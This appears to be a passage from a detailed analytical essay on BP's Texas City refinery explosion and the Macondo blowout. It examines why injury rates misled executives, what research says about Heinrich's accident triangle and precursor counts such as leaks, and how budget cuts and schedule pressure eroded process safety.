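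Other data, such as the leak count and the closure rate, had no effect on anyone's pay. Adding them to the bonus formula would change that, but it would also give staff more reason to mark problems as closed before fixing them. At the Cherry Point refinery, BP's auditors found in 2005 that staff had marked an earlier finding about fire-water tests as closed because they intended to do the tests. At Carson, the Baker Panel's engineers found that staff closed audit actions once they had a plan for dealing with them. Nobody has shown that this happened at Texas City, but a closure rate of 95 per cent is reassuring only if "closed" means that someone has fixed the problem.

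The third failure was that BP misread the data it had. The Baker Panel found that BP took its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. It also found that BP tracked some figures relevant to process safety but apparently "did not understand or accept" what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. The panel was right to include "apparently", because it was inferring what managers thought from documents and interviews. It did not say whether BP had failed to understand the figures or had refused to accept them.

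BP's vice-president for health, safety and the environment in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because its injury rates had improved. His account is the best evidence that the misreading affected a decision. The executives gave the improved injury rates more weight than three deaths, a $30 million fire and a rising number of leaks.

BP's figures became easier to misread as they moved up the company, because reports at the level of the refining and marketing business no longer showed each refinery separately. For example, if leaks at Texas City rose by 208 while leaks at four other refineries each fell by 50, the total would rise by only eight, and an executive who saw only the total would have no reason to worry.

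Some people at BP understood the problem. In 2000 the company's complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious incidents, including a large fire, and British investigators criticised BP for drawing conclusions about major hazards from its lost-time injury figures. In a 2004 article on the lessons, three BP process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, warned that such figures were a poor indication of process safety.

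BP's reporting did not change right away after the explosion. In June 2005, less than three months later, the company prepared a paper setting out its "key messages" on safety. The Baker Panel found that the paper covered the history of deaths and injuries but included no process safety indicators. The refining business's annual safety report for 2005 tracked eight measures, four about injuries or driving and four about the environment.

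## Whether injury rates can predict major accidents

BP's executives trusted the injury rates at Texas City and were wrong, but two disasters can't show that injury rates are a poor guide in general. Investigators study plants that have exploded, so they rarely see those that had low injury rates and no explosion. Suppose 2 of every 100 refineries with low injury rates explode, and 6 of every 100 with high rates. Refineries with low rates would then have a third of the risk, yet investigators would still find two disasters at refineries with excellent injury records. Only data from many sites, including those without accidents, can show whether injury rates predict major accidents.

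### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that minor injuries predict serious ones comes largely from H. W. Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention. In 1931 he estimated that of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Frank Bird later drew up another version from 1,753,498 reported accidents, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each major injury. Bird called it foolish to direct all effort at the few serious events when the 630 cases of property damage and near misses offered so much more to work with (quoted in Hollnagel, 2015).

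If the ratios were fixed, a manager who halved the minor injuries would also halve the major ones. The idea was attractive because a large plant has enough minor injuries to count every month, and a supervisor can do something about most of them. Heinrich also blamed 88 per cent of accidents on unsafe acts by workers. His work became the basis of behaviour-based safety, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. This approach tries to identify and change unsafe habits, as Texas City did with its 48,000 observations in 2004.

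The evidence behind the original triangle is poor. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that nobody has been able to find Heinrich's data. Heinrich also changed what the ratios described between editions of his book. The 330 accidents all had the same cause in the first edition, were of the same kind in the second, and also involved the same person in the third. He did not explain the changes or mention any new data.

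Heinrich's "major injury" was also much milder than it sounds. It meant any case reported to an insurer or the state, which covered nearly everything beyond first aid and was close to what American firms now call a recordable injury. The triangle therefore linked scratches and near misses to recordable injuries, but did not link recordable injuries to deaths or explosions. Many people have misread this. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle*, a recent study of Chinese chemical accidents, still puts death at the top of Heinrich's triangle.

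Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's ratios, the worker has a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury. The ratio of harmless to deadly events depends on the hazard, so it differs between a fall down a shaft and a trip on a level floor.

Heinrich's idea is still sensible within a single hazard. A site where people often nearly fall from a height will probably have a fatal fall eventually, and preventing the near-falls should help. But it is a mistake to use a plant's total number of minor injuries, most of them cuts, strains and slips, to predict an explosion.

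The table shows how much the causes can differ, using data on American mines for 2000 to 2012 from *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020). It gives the percentage of each kind of event that had a given cause. A dash means the cause was not among the ten most common.

| Cause | Deaths | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling material | – | 34 | – |
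| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Roof falls | 9 | 3 | 73 |

A mine could cut its lost-time injuries by a third by eliminating every injury from handling material, but barely change the number of deaths.

Insurance claims are also evidence against a fixed ratio of minor to serious injuries. Manuele cites US workers' compensation data for 1999 and 2003, when claims were becoming less frequent. Claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. But since the expensive claims also fell, these figures are compatible with a weaker link between minor and serious injuries.

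### Injury rates and chemical accidents

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Linking OII and RMP data*, tested whether facilities with better everyday safety have fewer major accidents. They combined US records from 1996 to 2000 of the injuries and illnesses that workplaces reported to OSHA and the chemical accidents that facilities reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. They could match injury records to 1,086 of the 15,219 facilities that held large stocks of toxic or flammable chemicals.

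The 53 facilities that had a serious chemical accident had 2.62 injuries a year per 100 workers, 24 per cent fewer than the rest. An accident counted as serious if it killed someone, did at least $100,000 of damage, harmed the environment, or forced people to evacuate or stay indoors. The difference probably arose because the sample mixed very different industries. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small chemical hazards, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and large hazards.

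To deal with this, Elliott and colleagues gave each facility a hazard score. For each chemical, they divided the largest quantity on site by the quantity at which the facility had to report it, and took the logarithm to base 2:

hazard score = sum over all chemicals of log₂(largest quantity on site ÷ reporting threshold)

A facility with one chemical at four times the threshold scores 2, and each doubling of the amount adds 1. Once the researchers compared facilities with similar scores, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and chemical accidents. The p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no link, was 0.091 for serious accidents and 0.14 for accidents that injured someone.

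The researchers tested two claims. They found no support for the first, that a low injury rate is enough to indicate a low risk of chemical accidents. They found a hint of support for the second, that a high injury rate indicates a high risk. Facilities with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers seemed to have more chemical accidents in which people got hurt. This may partly be double counting, because a worker injured in a chemical accident could appear in both sets of records.

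The result gives no support for treating a low injury rate as a sign that a major accident is unlikely, but it does not prove that injury rates and major accidents are unrelated. With only 53 facilities in the serious group, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Most of the accidents it covered were also much smaller than Texas City, where losses were 15,000 times the study's $100,000 threshold.

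### Deaths in mines

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used a much larger sample and a better design for testing prediction. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there the next year. At least one death occurred in 668 mine-years (a mine-year is one mine observed for one year).

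The table shows how much the odds of a death rose with each additional incident in the previous year. An odds ratio of 1.10 means the odds were 10 per cent higher. The odds ratios in the last column are adjusted for the hours worked at the mine and for its other incidents.

| One more of these in the previous year | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
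| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent effect came from size, since mines with more workers tend to have more injuries and more deaths. After the adjustment for size, only the rarest injuries and the events that injured nobody still predicted deaths. The two kinds of injury that no longer predicted deaths made up about 99 per cent of all non-fatal injuries, so they would dominate any injury rate.

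One comparison in the same study gives more support to using injury rates to predict deaths. Mines that had a death the following year averaged 3.62 lost-time injuries per 100 workers, compared with 1.70 at the others. But 46 per cent of the mines dug sand and gravel, and 20 per cent were coal mines. Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine, so the gap may largely reflect that some kinds of mining are more dangerous than others. Their result for events without injuries has the same weakness, because nearly three quarters of those events were roof falls, and a mine that reports roof falls is probably underground.

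Even so, it makes sense that the events without injuries were better predictors than ordinary injuries. The regulator required mines to report roof falls, fires, explosions, floods and hoist failures, all of which can kill several people at once. These are close to what an oil company would call process safety incidents.

The study provides little evidence about disasters specifically. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had a death in a given year, so the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, counted the same as a truck accident that killed one person. This was a reasonable way to keep one event from dominating the results, but it means they mostly predicted accidents with one victim.

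The researchers' evidence for Heinrich's triangle depended on how they grouped the injuries. Under the regulator's categories, an injury that needed only medical treatment raised the unadjusted odds of a death more than one that caused lost working days, the reverse of what the triangle implies. The expected order appeared when they grouped mines by total days lost instead. After adjusting for hours worked, the odds of a death were 1.75 times as high at mines that lost 17 to 100 days as at mines that lost none, and 2.69 times as high at mines that lost more than 100. However, the researchers chose these groups after trying several, which makes the pattern less convincing.

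Moore and colleagues concluded that reducing minor incidents should be expected to reduce deaths, but their data can't establish this. A well-run mine may have fewer of both because of its equipment and managers, in which case a campaign against minor incidents alone might do little to reduce deaths.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction organisations. (TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is another name for the recordable injury rate.) It found that 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the rate was random and that the rate had no association with deaths. It gives the total time worked as 3.26 trillion hours, which can't be right, because the ten organisations would have needed about 109 million full-time workers.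 The error may be only in that figure, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the paper's data analysis.

Their argument about chance follows from how few injuries most firms have, and does not depend on the data. A firm with one recordable injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0. Their method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.18 to 5.66, which is roughly the range of underlying rates compatible with that record. If the firm had two injuries in the same number of hours the following year, its rate would double, but this would not show that anything had changed.

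The injury rate is more precise at a large refinery. For a site with 1,800 employees, as Texas City had, a rate of 1.0 means 18 cases a year, and the same method gives an interval of 0.63 to 1.58. A fall from 1.4 to 1.0 in one year could easily be due to chance. But Texas City's rate was a third of the industry average, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

Hallowell and colleagues conclude that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons. They may be right, but they also found that injury rates are mostly random, which weakens their evidence. A mostly random measure can't correlate strongly with anything, even if the same bad management causes both injuries and deaths. Their advice not to use injury rates to judge managers or compare contractors over short periods is sounder. They found that past rates predicted future rates only with more than 100 months of data, and Texas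 City had nine plant managers in about that length of time.

### What a clean record can show

A company could ignore injuries and simply point out that it has never had a catastrophe. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the probability of ten years without one is:

P(no catastrophe in ten years) = (1 − yearly risk)¹⁰

A plant with a 1 per cent yearly risk of a major accident has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. A plant with a 5 per cent yearly risk is five times as dangerous but still has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. An inspector who initially thought a plant was equally likely to be either kind should be only 60 per cent confident, after ten years without a major accident, that it is the safer kind.

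The same formula gives an upper limit on the yearly risk. Setting the probability of ten clean years to 0.05 gives a limit of about 26 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten clean years therefore rule out only risks above roughly one catastrophe every four years. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 298 clean years.

Combining data from many plants is much quicker. The 149 refineries in the United States at the time of the Texas City explosion would together accumulate 298 years of operation in two calendar years. But companies and regulators need to know which refinery is about to explode, and the combined figure can't show that because it is an industry average.

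### Counting precursors

A precursor is an event that could have become a major accident if more barriers had failed. Norway's oil and gas industry treats hydrocarbon leaks as precursors and uses their yearly number as an indicator of how well its equipment contains oil and gas. Røed, Vinnem and Nistov studied the causes of leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second in *Artikkel om årsakene til hydrokarbonlekkasjer på norsk sokkel*. In *On the analysis of hydrocarbon leaks in the Norwegian offshore industry*, Vinnem (2012) describes several Norwegian leaks from the previous ten years as near misses that could have caused a catastrophic fire or explosion.

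Leaks are useful because there are more of them. For small risks:

yearly risk of catastrophe ≈ precursors per year × chance that one becomes a catastrophe

Suppose that one serious leak in a thousand ends in a catastrophe. A plant with 10 serious leaks a year then has a yearly risk of about 1 per cent, and a plant with 50 has a risk of about 5 per cent. It would be hard to distinguish these plants from a decade without a catastrophe, but a single year of leak counts would be enough, because even with chance variation the first would usually have between 4 and 17 leaks and the second between 37 and 64.

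Leaks also have a physical connection to explosions that slips and cuts lack. Oil or gas normally has to escape before it can explode on a platform, so preventing leaks helps prevent explosions. This physical connection matters because there are too few explosions to test statistically whether leaks predict them.

Researchers can at least test what predicts leaks. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) compared a survey of 2,188 workers at an oil and gas company with leaks on 28 offshore installations. Installations where workers gave more negative answers about safety had more leaks in the following 12 months. This suggests that workers' opinions provide some information about process safety, which the surveys at BP's five refineries could not show. However, the study covers only one company, and 28 installations is a small sample.

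Each kind of accident has to be tracked through its own precursors. Kicks are a better guide to a crew's ability to control a well than leaks from a platform's pipes, which reveal little about it. At a hearing in July 2012, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that Australia and Norway required companies to report kicks to the regulator but the United States did not, according to Safety+Health's *Missing the 'bigger picture'*. A month before the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon crew had taken 33 minutes to notice a kick. One rig may have too few kicks to reveal a trend, but a regulator that collects reports from every rig can see whether crews are getting slower to notice them.

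The Norwegian figures for 2021 show why it helps to keep such counts separate. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway reported that leaks at onshore plants were still rising after a sharp increase the year before. Offshore, leaks stayed fairly low but well control incidents increased, with only one of them serious.

Precursor counts also have weaknesses, and under-reporting is probably the worst. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes a study of accidents in a metal-cutting workplace during which the recorded accident rate fell by nearly 40 per cent. The researchers had asked for extra information about each accident, and many employees did not bother to report minor injuries. The rate rose again after the study. Conversely, when a plant makes reporting easier, its count can rise and make it look more dangerous, even though managers now know more about its hazards.

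Leak counts depend on how a leak is defined. If a regulator raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 kilograms per second, the count would fall even if the leaks themselves had not changed. A company can compare its counts over time only if it keeps the definition fixed or recalculates the old figures using the new definition.

An accurate count of events can also fail to show a change in how dangerous each event is. Texas City's leak figures did not show that BP had put occupied trailers near a vent. If a plant halves its leaks but doubles the chance that each one causes a catastrophe, its yearly risk stays the same. Røed, Vinnem and Nistov similarly argue that counting leaks is not enough, because a company has to know why they happen before it can choose a remedy.

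One response is to check the barriers directly. Since 2020, Hallowell's research group has turned to replacements for the injury rate, which it lists in CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*. One, from 2023, measures whether controls are in place wherever workers face a hazard with enough energy to kill or badly injure them. An assessor can do this without waiting for an accident or a near miss.

Any of these measures can become unreliable once pay depends on it. A supervisor with a bonus for fewer leaks has a reason to estimate a leak at just under the threshold. Staff at two BP refineries did something similar when they marked safety actions closed before finishing them. Readings that instruments store automatically, such as the liquid level in the Texas City tower, are harder to manipulate.

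## Cost pressure: what the budgets and schedules show

Counting leaks and overdue inspections makes a refinery safer only if someone then pays for the repairs. At Texas City, BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had cut repair spending for years. The Macondo well was weeks behind schedule, and most precautions would have delayed it further.

Investigators largely agree that these pressures affected safety. They disagree about whether anyone at BP knowingly put money ahead of safety, or whether people under pressure made many small savings without working out the combined risk.

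### A decade of cuts at Texas City

In 2002 the new director of BP's group of sites south of Houston thought the Texas City refinery's infrastructure and equipment were "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which reported in August. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the study raised serious concerns about a major accident and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance, mostly for storage tanks, docks and utilities. It also found faults in the process units, which turn crude oil into fuel and where the 2005 explosion began. It proposed no specific sum for these units but recommended a further study of what they needed, which BP never carried out.

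BP's vice-president for refining then asked how the site had "gotten into such a poor state". In October 2002 the consultancy A.T. Kearney answered in a second study that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". The table shows the cuts.

| Spending at Texas City | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs, such as pay, training and routine maintenance | 1992–1999 | 52% |
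| All maintenance | 1992–1999 | 41% |
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | 84% |
| Capital spending on safe operation, health and the environment | 1992–2002 | 78% |

Amoco owned the refinery for most of this period. In 1999 BP's chief executive told the merged company's business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25 per cent from the 1998 level by 2001. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23 per cent in the first year. If that figure and the 52 per cent in the table cover the same costs, Amoco had cut them by more than a third before the merger. BP's further cuts included inspection staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. Capital spending to keep the plant safe and legal fell by $33 million, or 45 per cent, in one year.

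The Baker Panel reports that BP had asked its refineries to make the 25 per cent cut without endangering their plants. But the A.T. Kearney study found that managers had based each maintenance budget on the previous year's spending, not on what the refinery needed. Under that method, if a refinery puts off a repair, the next year's budget starts from the lower spending, even though the repair still has to be done.

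Eleven days before the date on the second study, the vice-president for refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The manager of the western half of Texas City, which included the unit that later exploded, told supervisors not to compromise safety, but also not to start any new training courses. The refinery's central training staff had already been shrinking, from 30 people in 1997 to eight in 2004, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues* (2006). The trainer for the unit that exploded spent only 5 per cent of working time on training.

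### Repairs that could wait

A fire in March 2004 shows how this pressure affected a single repair. In 2003 an inspector had recommended examining a furnace's outlet pipe, but nobody did. Near the end of a maintenance shutdown, workers discovered that part of the pipe had worn thin. Repairing it conflicted with the restart date, so the refinery restarted the unit with the thin pipe in place. The pipe ruptured, and the fire caused $30 million of damage.

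BP's inquiry into the fire found "intimidation to meet schedule and budget", that people at the refinery justified putting off repairs, and that the company did not encourage bad news. The refinery's maintenance manager and a senior manager from its western half were on the investigating team, which makes the findings more credible because they were criticising how their own refinery worked.

A year later, managers let the start-up go ahead even though they knew that the level gauge, a pressure valve and the sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) were faulty on the tower that overflowed. The CSB found that in both cases the refinery skipped critical repairs because the shutdown schedule left no time for them. A bigger maintenance budget alone might not have changed either decision, since somebody would still have had to delay a restart.

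### The flare BP did not install

The unit that exploded, an isomerisation unit, made components for petrol. It had 58 emergency relief valves that emptied into a drum with a stack open to the air, and the liquid escaped from this stack in 2005. A flare is safer because it burns flammable vapour before it can spread, while a drum at its base catches any liquid. Over the 15 years before the explosion, Amoco and then BP dropped several proposals to replace stacks like this one, mainly because of cost. One was a $400 million Amoco project in 1993 that would have removed every such stack at the refinery and rebuilt its sewers.

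A much cheaper opportunity to connect the isomerisation unit to a flare came in January 2002, when engineers designing a flare line for a new unit asked whether to make the pipe big enough for both units. A smaller pipe would save $150,000. The refinery's management chose the smaller pipe and told the engineers to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The CSB attributes the decision to financial pressure and uncertainty about future regulations.

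The $150,000 was only the saving on the pipe. Connecting the unit safely to a flare would presumably have cost much more, partly because the existing drum was too small to hold a large release of liquid. But suppose the whole job had cost $15 million. The explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, so removing even a 1 per cent chance of it would have been worth the money, leaving the deaths aside. A chance of that size was plausible, since two of the eight earlier releases from the same system had caught fire.

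The refinery again considered connecting the drum to a flare that summer, as one option in Clean Streams, a project to reduce emissions of benzene, a toxic chemical. The project team needed an up-to-date study of the unit's relief valves and discovered in September that there wasn't one. The refinery should have completed it by 1993, and budget cuts had delayed it until the end of 2004. The team chose a different design that left the relief valves venting into the drum. As the estimated cost of Clean Streams rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed the project to meeting the legal limit for benzene and cancelled the work on the isomerisation unit.

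In its preliminary findings in 2006, the CSB said that the refinery had rejected the flare "to economize". Its final report gives a fuller account, in which cost was behind the choice of pipe in January but worked indirectly in the summer, by delaying a study that engineers needed to design the flare. The people who postponed the study may never have thought about a flare, and the Clean Streams team was thinking about benzene. The CSB also found that the project did not consider the company's own safety standards, one of which called for phasing out stacks like the refinery's.

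### Did BP withhold money for safety?

BP objected to this account of its budgets. In a trade press report by Snow (2006), a company spokesman said that maintenance spending at Texas City had risen by 40 per cent over five years and that spending per barrel processed was above the industry average. BP's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause of the explosion.

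Maintenance spending at Texas City did increase. The CSB put the rise at 33 per cent for 2003 and 2004, but found that a significant part of it came from breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Repairing a burst pipe adds to the maintenance total without making the other pipes any safer. Spending had also started from a low level. If BP's figure of a 40 per cent increase is measured from 1999, maintenance spending was still about a sixth below its 1992 level, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

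High maintenance spending can become a reason for more cuts. Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries, found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar plants. In 2004 the refinery's managers aimed to close this 25 per cent gap. Part of the gap may have been waste, but a neglected refinery also spends more on repairs because it breaks down more often, and cutting its budget to match its competitors' could make the neglect worse.

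BP's finding about immediate causes is also compatible with the CSB's conclusion. The immediate cause was that operators overfilled a tower. The CSB examined why the training, equipment and staffing were so poor, and concluded that budget cuts had impaired process safety. It also found that the refinery had cut costs without first formally reviewing the effect on safety.

In late 2004 BP ordered another 25 per cent cut, this time to the 2005 capital budgets of its US refineries. Texas City had just made a profit of more than $1 billion, the most of any BP refinery. Its site manager argued that the cut was too deep and asked BP to restore the money for safety and maintenance, but BP restored less than half of the cut. The cut is mainly evidence of BP's priorities after a year with three deaths and a large fire. It probably did little further damage to the equipment before the explosion in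 March, because the budget year had barely begun.

The Baker Panel was more cautious than the CSB. It believed BP had been too slow to make up for years of low funding, but lacked the information to say whether the company had ever intentionally withheld money for safety because of cost. It had not seen the refineries' detailed budget requests, and most of the plant managers from 2000 to 2004 had left their posts. BP's budgets also had no separate category for safety.

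BP staff told the panel that requests for money to comply with the law or keep a refinery running usually received full funding. The vice-president for refining said he had never known BP to refuse a refinery the money to fix a known safety problem, but he accepted that some refineries had received too little investment. Both statements could be true if managers were asking for less than their plants needed. The panel could not tell whether managers had failed to see the need or had kept their requests low because they thought their superiors wanted this. BP's chief executive, John Browne, favoured something like the first explanation, telling staff in 2006 that refineries had got used to making do and had stopped noticing what they lacked.

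In the dispute over the 2005 budget, the site manager asked for money and got only part of it. This alone doesn't show that BP refused to fix a particular hazard it knew about.

A strategy document from July 2004 comes closer to showing a deliberate trade-off. Managers at Texas City wrote that, where possible, they were choosing "more people-dependent and operational controls" over new hardware. They recognised that this saved capital but left staff with a "shrinking margin for human error". They also saw that it would succeed only if the refinery invested in its people, but the refinery had halved its training budget since 1998. They named only risks to compliance and operating costs, so the document does not show that they knowingly accepted a greater risk of an explosion.

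The panel also warned against judging safety by the size of a budget. The refineries with the most reliable equipment often don't spend the most on maintenance, and extra money does little good if a refinery spends it badly. For example, most of the $235 million that the first study recommended would have gone to docks and tanks.

### Time and money at Macondo

Carl Barbier, the federal judge who tried the case, found that when BP finished drilling at Macondo on 9 April 2010, the well was 54 days behind schedule and about $60 million over budget, and that each extra day cost about $1 million. The delay therefore accounted for most of the overrun. At that daily rate, a 12-hour test costs half a million dollars in rig time alone. BP also needed the rig at two other wells, and stood to lose its lease on one of them if drilling there did not start by 16 May.

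The National Commission listed choices that made a blowout more likely. Its staff charted 11 actions that saved time but added risk, and BP employees onshore took most of them, according to City A.M.'s *BP put speed ahead of safety, says US report*. One was not waiting for more centralisers, which keep the steel casing centred in the hole so that cement can spread evenly around it. Another was not installing additional plugs and barriers.

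In text published in January 2011, the commission identified nine risky decisions, according to *Commission Identifies Deepwater Horizon Missteps* (2011), an article from API, the oil industry's trade association. In one example, BP asked to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well, and government regulators approved the request within 90 minutes. The commission concluded that the cumulative risk from all the mistakes was "both unreasonably large and avoidable", according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*.

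A list like this is good evidence that the crew and engineers left out many precautions, but weaker evidence of why. Almost any precaution on a drilling rig takes time, so leaving one out will nearly always save time, whatever the reason. The list also covers only the choices that added risk, and BP made some expensive choices to reduce it. After the rock at the bottom of the well fractured on 4 April, BP spent five days pumping in material to strengthen the rock. It later stopped 1,840 feet short of the planned depth and gave up its deeper targets, because drilling further would have endangered the well.

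BP's critics also faulted at least one choice that turned out to be defensible. Several parties at the trial argued that BP had chosen a single long string of casing over a safer design to save money. Barbier found that cost was one of several factors, that BP's engineers had debated the question thoroughly, and that the choice did not contribute to the blowout.

### Deliberate choices and accumulated pressure

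In November 2010 the commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said that his team had found no case of anyone consciously choosing money over safety. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) questioned how the commission could reach this view when so many of BP's decisions had saved time and money and added risk. Bartlit complained that the media had drawn "overarching conclusions" from what he said. BP's own December 2005 report on Texas City similarly found no evidence that anyone had consciously or intentionally put others at risk, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*.

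A congressional committee had taken a harsher view of Macondo. In a letter quoted in Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*, the committee wrote that BP appeared to have made several dangerous decisions "for economic reasons", despite warnings from its own staff and contractors.

Barbier's ruling in 2014, which found BP grossly negligent, supports the committee on some of these decisions. He listed eight negligent acts by BP that caused the disaster and called three of them profit-driven:

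- drilling the last 100 feet of the well
- not running an instrument down the well to check the cement
- using a fluid made from material for plugging cracks in rock to separate the drilling mud from the seawater that replaced it

The last 100 feet of drilling are the strongest example. Drilling mud must be heavy enough to hold back the oil and gas but light enough not to crack the rock, and by then almost no weight would do both. BP kept drilling so that the well would pass through the whole main reservoir. An expert for the US government called this one of the most dangerous things he had seen in 20 years. BP's expert replied that the drilling had finished safely days before the blowout. Barbier saw some merit in this argument, but found that the extra drilling had left the hole fragile and full of debris, which led to the cement ending up in the wrong place.

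On 20 April the crew ran a pressure test to find out whether the cement had sealed the well. The test failed, but BP's senior representative on the rig accepted it as a success and ordered the crew to continue removing the heavy mud. Barbier treated this as the most serious mistake, but he did not include it in his list of profit-driven decisions. Repeating the test would have been a very small burden compared with the danger, so saving money alone does not explain the decision well. But a crew that is weeks late may be quicker to accept a doubtful result.

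Bartlit and Barbier contradict each other less directly than it seems. Bartlit was describing what his team had found by November 2010, while Barbier had the evidence from a trial. They were also describing different things. An engineer can skip a test to save a day and believe that the well is safe without it. Profit then drives the decision, but the engineer has not consciously given up any safety. One BP geologist described something like this after the well took a kick in March 2010. He wrote that the drilling team had known the limits and exceeded them with a "we can get away with this" attitude.

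Small risks of this kind compound quickly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each of nine choices saves half a day and makes a blowout 30 per cent more likely. Together they save $4.5 million in rig time and make a blowout more than ten times as likely, since 1.3 to the ninth power is about 10.6. A manager who would never accept a tenfold increase in risk might still approve each choice separately.

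The evidence from Texas City fits this pattern better than it fits a deliberate sacrifice of safety, though the Baker Panel never received the budget requests that might show otherwise. Drilling the last 100 feet at Macondo was closer to a deliberate gamble, because BP's staff knew how little margin they had. A rule against knowingly trading safety for money might have stopped that decision, but it would have done little about the delayed relief valve study or the thin furnace pipe, where someone had to compare the latest saving with all the earlier ones. The CSB found that one BP refinery manager did this in 1999. He thought a 25 per cent cut was unsafe because it followed years of earlier cuts, and he refused to make it in full.

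## What executives and directors knew, and why they did not act

By February 2005, BP's senior refining executives had heard in person about many of the weaknesses at Texas City that investigators later blamed for the explosion. These included worn equipment, poor training and budget cuts, but nobody had told the executives which unit would explode. It is less clear how much BP's directors knew. At Macondo, the people whose decisions a court found reckless worked well below executive level.

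### Lessons from Grangemouth

BP had an early chance to learn from the three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in 2000. That October, John Browne, the group chief executive, told staff in the company magazine that BP would learn from them.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published its findings in 2003. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the regulator found that BP's decentralised management had prevented a consistent strategy for avoiding major accidents. It also advised company directors to monitor the risk of such accidents themselves. BP's own engineers wrote in a 2004 article on the incidents that safety was "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions" and that staff under cost pressure eventually stopped asking the right questions.

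These lessons applied closely to Texas City, whose process safety manager had helped write the article. But the CSB found that a number of managers, including executives, knew little about the lessons. BP also did not review its refineries worldwide to see where else they applied.

### The warnings about Texas City

The table lists the main warnings about the refinery and the most senior people known to have received them.

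| Date | Warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | A study raised serious concerns about a major accident | Executives in London |
| March 2004 | Auditors found that BP's business units did not understand or address major hazards | Chief executive of refining and marketing |
| September 2004 | Texas City ranked as high risk for process safety | BP's refining leadership meeting |
| October 2004 | Texas City's managers described that year's deaths | Chief executive of refining and marketing, and the senior executive team |
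| 15 February 2005 | Texas City's managers described its condition, budget and culture | Group and North American vice-presidents for refining |
| 15 March 2005 | The site's safety plan warned of a death within 12 to 18 months | The refinery's own managers |

The 2002 study also found that the refinery had excellent personal safety but deficient equipment, training and leadership. Executives who read it already had evidence that a plant with a good injury rate could still be dangerous.

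In a March 2004 review, BP's internal auditors in London compared 35 audits of business units from the previous year, including Texas City's. They found four common failings: tolerance of rule-breaking, poor safety management systems, leaders who did not understand safety well enough, and too little monitoring. The chief executive of refining and marketing responded by telling the heads of business units to review vehicle safety and the rules for hazardous jobs, such as working at height. The CSB criticised him for focusing on compliance with rules and neglecting the other failings.

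Managers at Texas City followed the same approach and punished rule-breaking more readily. In September 2004, two workers died while opening a pipe. The site's manager said the crew had followed the established procedure for locking out the pump and had broken no work rules. The pipework had no valve for checking whether it was still under pressure. The refinery's managers showed the senior executives photographs of the dead that October, but still attributed the site's problems mainly to a casual attitude to rules and personal risk. The executives were paying attention to safety, but stricter enforcement of the rules would not have prevented these two deaths.

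The refinery's managers were much franker when they briefed the two vice-presidents in February 2005. They told them about the three deaths in 2004, the unfinished process safety work and the findings of the Telos survey, and graded the availability of the site's equipment "D". They also asked for $41 million of the 2005 budget cuts to be restored in 2006. That would have been too late, because the explosion happened five weeks after the briefing.

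Five days after the briefing, the refinery's safety manager wrote, "I truly believe that we are on the verge of something bigger happening". The plan that warned of a death was dated eight days before the explosion. Two days later, the site's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

The plan's warning was roughly what the refinery's history would suggest, since 23 workers had died there in 30 years, or about one every 16 months. In 2001, managers had made a similar forecast of a death within three to four years, and had concentrated on workers' unsafe acts. The 2005 warning is evidence that managers expected more deaths at the refinery, but not that they foresaw an explosion that would kill 15 people.

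The executives knew enough to discuss intervening at the refinery before improved injury rates reassured them, so ignorance can't fully explain why they left it to its own managers. It is impossible to say whether intervening would have prevented the explosion, because the CSB does not record what the executives would have done.

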